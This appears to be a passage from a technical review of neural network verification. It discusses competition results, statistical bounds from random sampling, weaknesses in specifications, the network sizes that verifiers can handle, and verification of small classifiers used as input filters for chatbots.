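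SobolBox did worse on 21 properties of networks that generate road pictures. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of these and found counterexamples to twelve. SobolBox found ten counterexamples and received two penalties, probably for declaring that the two properties whose violations it missed were true. It also received credit for nine true properties, one more than either of the leading verifiers proved. The organisers accept a claim that a property is true unless somebody refutes it, so this credit does not establish that the ninth property is true. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "true" raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

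A random sample can still show that violations are rare. If they make up a share r of all inputs, the probability that N independent samples miss every one is

(1 − r)^N.

For N = 10,000 and r = 0.03%, this probability is about 5%. So if 10,000 samples contain no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For other large samples with no violations, the limit is roughly 3/N. Ouroboros proved such a limit for its Bloom filter by adding up verified boxes, whereas a sample supports one only at a given confidence level.

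Han and colleagues relied on such samples for their microgrid network. In the final validation, the network made no errors on 40,000 settings it had classified as stable. Taken alone, this result puts the rate of wrong approvals below 0.0075% with 95% confidence. Han and colleagues call a network that passes this validation "almost certainly valid", which is fair only if it means that a random approval is almost certainly right, not that every approval is right.

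Repeated testing weakens the bound as well. More than 100 rounds passed between the network's first success on a simpler test and its final validation. If a developer ran the 40,000-sample test on 100 successive networks, each with an error rate of 0.0075%, each network would have a 5% chance of passing, and there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one passed. To keep 95% confidence over 100 attempts, the developer could claim only that the error rate is below about 0.019%. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing the finished network on a separate sample, where they found no wrong approvals.

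Their other application, a stability function for large power grids, combines proofs with random sampling. A solver checked small grids, initially with 6 to 15 connection points, over the whole range of settings. For each grid with at least 200 connection points, they instead tested 100 million random cases. Every grid reuses the same small neural networks, and Han and colleagues argue that success on enough small and medium-sized grids makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized ones "almost assured". They don't prove this, though it is plausible. A grid with 200 connection points has hundreds of inputs, and 100 million samples are too few to cover every combination of a high and a low value for even 27 of them.

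### The worst input

A low violation rate doesn't limit how bad the worst violation can be. If the taxi network breaks its rule on 0.01% of trips, it might predict fares of 2.99 euros or minus 5,000 euros for those trips. In either case, a random sample of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no violations.

To limit the worst violation, the developer needs another assumption, such as the steepness limit L used earlier to bound the number of rounds. Each of the n input variables is again scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the network breaks the rule by v at the worst input, it also breaks the rule at every input less than v/L away. These inputs fill a volume of at least (v/L)ⁿ, even if the worst input is in a corner of the range. With n = 5 and L = 10, a clean sample of 10,000 therefore rules out violations larger than about 2, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of a million lowers this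 limit only to about 0.8.

The violation rate in use can also be much higher than in the sample. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that simulate simple machines. A planner uses the simulation to choose its actions, and an acceptance test compares the program with the real machine in random runs. One machine is a cart with a wall in its path. With the wall in its most distant position, only 0.24% of random runs reach it, so there is a 79% chance that 100 runs would all miss it, in which case a program that leaves out the wall would pass.

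The planner calculated a large reward beyond the wall, so it drove the cart into the wall and got stuck there in every episode. The error was rare in the test but constant in use because it made the wrong actions appear rewarding. Aguilar Martín also used a steepness limit to find where the acceptance test gave provable information. Only 1.9% of the points where the planner queried the program were in that region. The machines are simple simulations, but the same problem can arise whenever a planner chooses actions based on a predictor's outputs.

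### The rule and the inputs it covers

Proving that a network satisfies a rule is of little use if the rule is poor. Jin and colleagues note that rules written by experts often cover only part of the input range and can be ambiguous, too broad or wrong in unusual cases. They quote a rule that a network choosing the quality of a video stream "should eventually avoid selecting the lowest resolution" if the video downloads faster than it plays. A verifier cannot check this until somebody decides how many steps "eventually" allows.

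Some specifications in the 2026 competition are precise but loose. One benchmark uses YOLO, a network that marks objects in a picture with boxes. The benchmark's specification holds if at least one box still identifies the right object after small changes to the picture. A network that also reported several nonexistent objects could satisfy it.

In another benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the specification limits how far its predictions may violate the grid's physical and operating constraints. The designers adjusted this limit according to whether a gradient attack could easily exceed it. This produces suitably difficult problems for comparing verifiers, but it makes the limit depend partly on what the network can achieve as well as on what the grid can tolerate.

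A verified result may cover a much smaller set of inputs than a reader would expect. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, for example by a shift of 0.01 mm or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such small movements is no evidence about whether the network still recognises the object as the robot drives across the room.

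Real systems can also leave the input set after verification. Han and colleagues tested their microgrid neural network on versions of the grid with one connection point removed. It made no errors in 40 of 42 cases, but in the other two it wrongly approved some unstable settings. An operator who disconnects part of the grid would therefore have to check the neural network again. A runtime check can detect inputs outside X, but the developer still has to decide what the system should do with them.

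### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition included 553 networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, and 3,618 problems, each pairing a network with a property. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The table shows the share of problems that the best verifier solved in some of the benchmarks.

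| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated road pictures | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image recognition, fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
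| Image recognition, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The ACAS Xu results show how much verifiers have improved. The original checks in 2017 took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks that generate road pictures are large but have only five inputs, and each property restricts these to small ranges. The 100-class image networks have fewer parameters but thousands of inputs. The success rate for the image networks is also lower because the benchmark's designers removed the pictures for which a simple method gave a proof.

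The largest network, with 138 million parameters, recognises objects in photographs. Its 18 properties concern changes to individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Counterexample-guided training often aims for a rule that holds over the entire input range, which is a much larger set. The rules for the controller certificates are of this kind, but the certificates have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

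Verification can take too long even for networks trained to make it easier. Kaulen used certified training to produce six image networks and checked 10,000 properties for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Verifying the network after every training round would repeat this delay.

### Large language models

Language models are far beyond these limits. They are transformers, and large ones have billions of parameters, while the competition's vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000. The benchmark's designers also reduced the number of layers and simplified the networks because transformers are difficult to verify.

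Writing the specification may be an even greater obstacle. For a rule such as "never give harmful medical advice", X would have to contain every relevant request and Y every acceptable reply. There is no obvious way to describe either as a set of numbers that a verifier can use.

The safeNLP benchmark verifies a much smaller part of a chatbot, the networks that detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or is making a medical request that could lead to harmful advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network takes 30 numbers as input. The designers take a sentence, generate variants with spelling changes, different words or new phrasing, and draw the smallest box that contains all their number lists. The property requires the network to recognise every point in this box as the same type of request. The networks have about 4,000 parameters,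 and each check may take 20 seconds.

A proof covers every variant whose numbers fall inside the box, including ones the designers never generated. Other ways of asking the same question may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may correspond to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. The proof also does not cover the chatbot's reply. The designers suggest using verified networks to filter the inputs of larger systems. They say researchers have not yet agreed on common benchmarks for verifying language systems.

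Developers can also verify a language model's output instead of the model itself. Liu and colleagues did this with regular expressions, where a program could fully compare each proposed pattern with the hidden one. The guarantee then applies to the proposed pattern, regardless of how the model produced it.

Sampling gives a weaker check. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, language models wrote the simulation programs from sampled runs. When the runs included contact with the cart's wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, the GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the runs included no such contact, every resulting program passed the acceptance test but lacked the rule. When the obstacle was a region in a plane, the models recovered the right rule in none of 156 attempts, even though the samples included contact with it.
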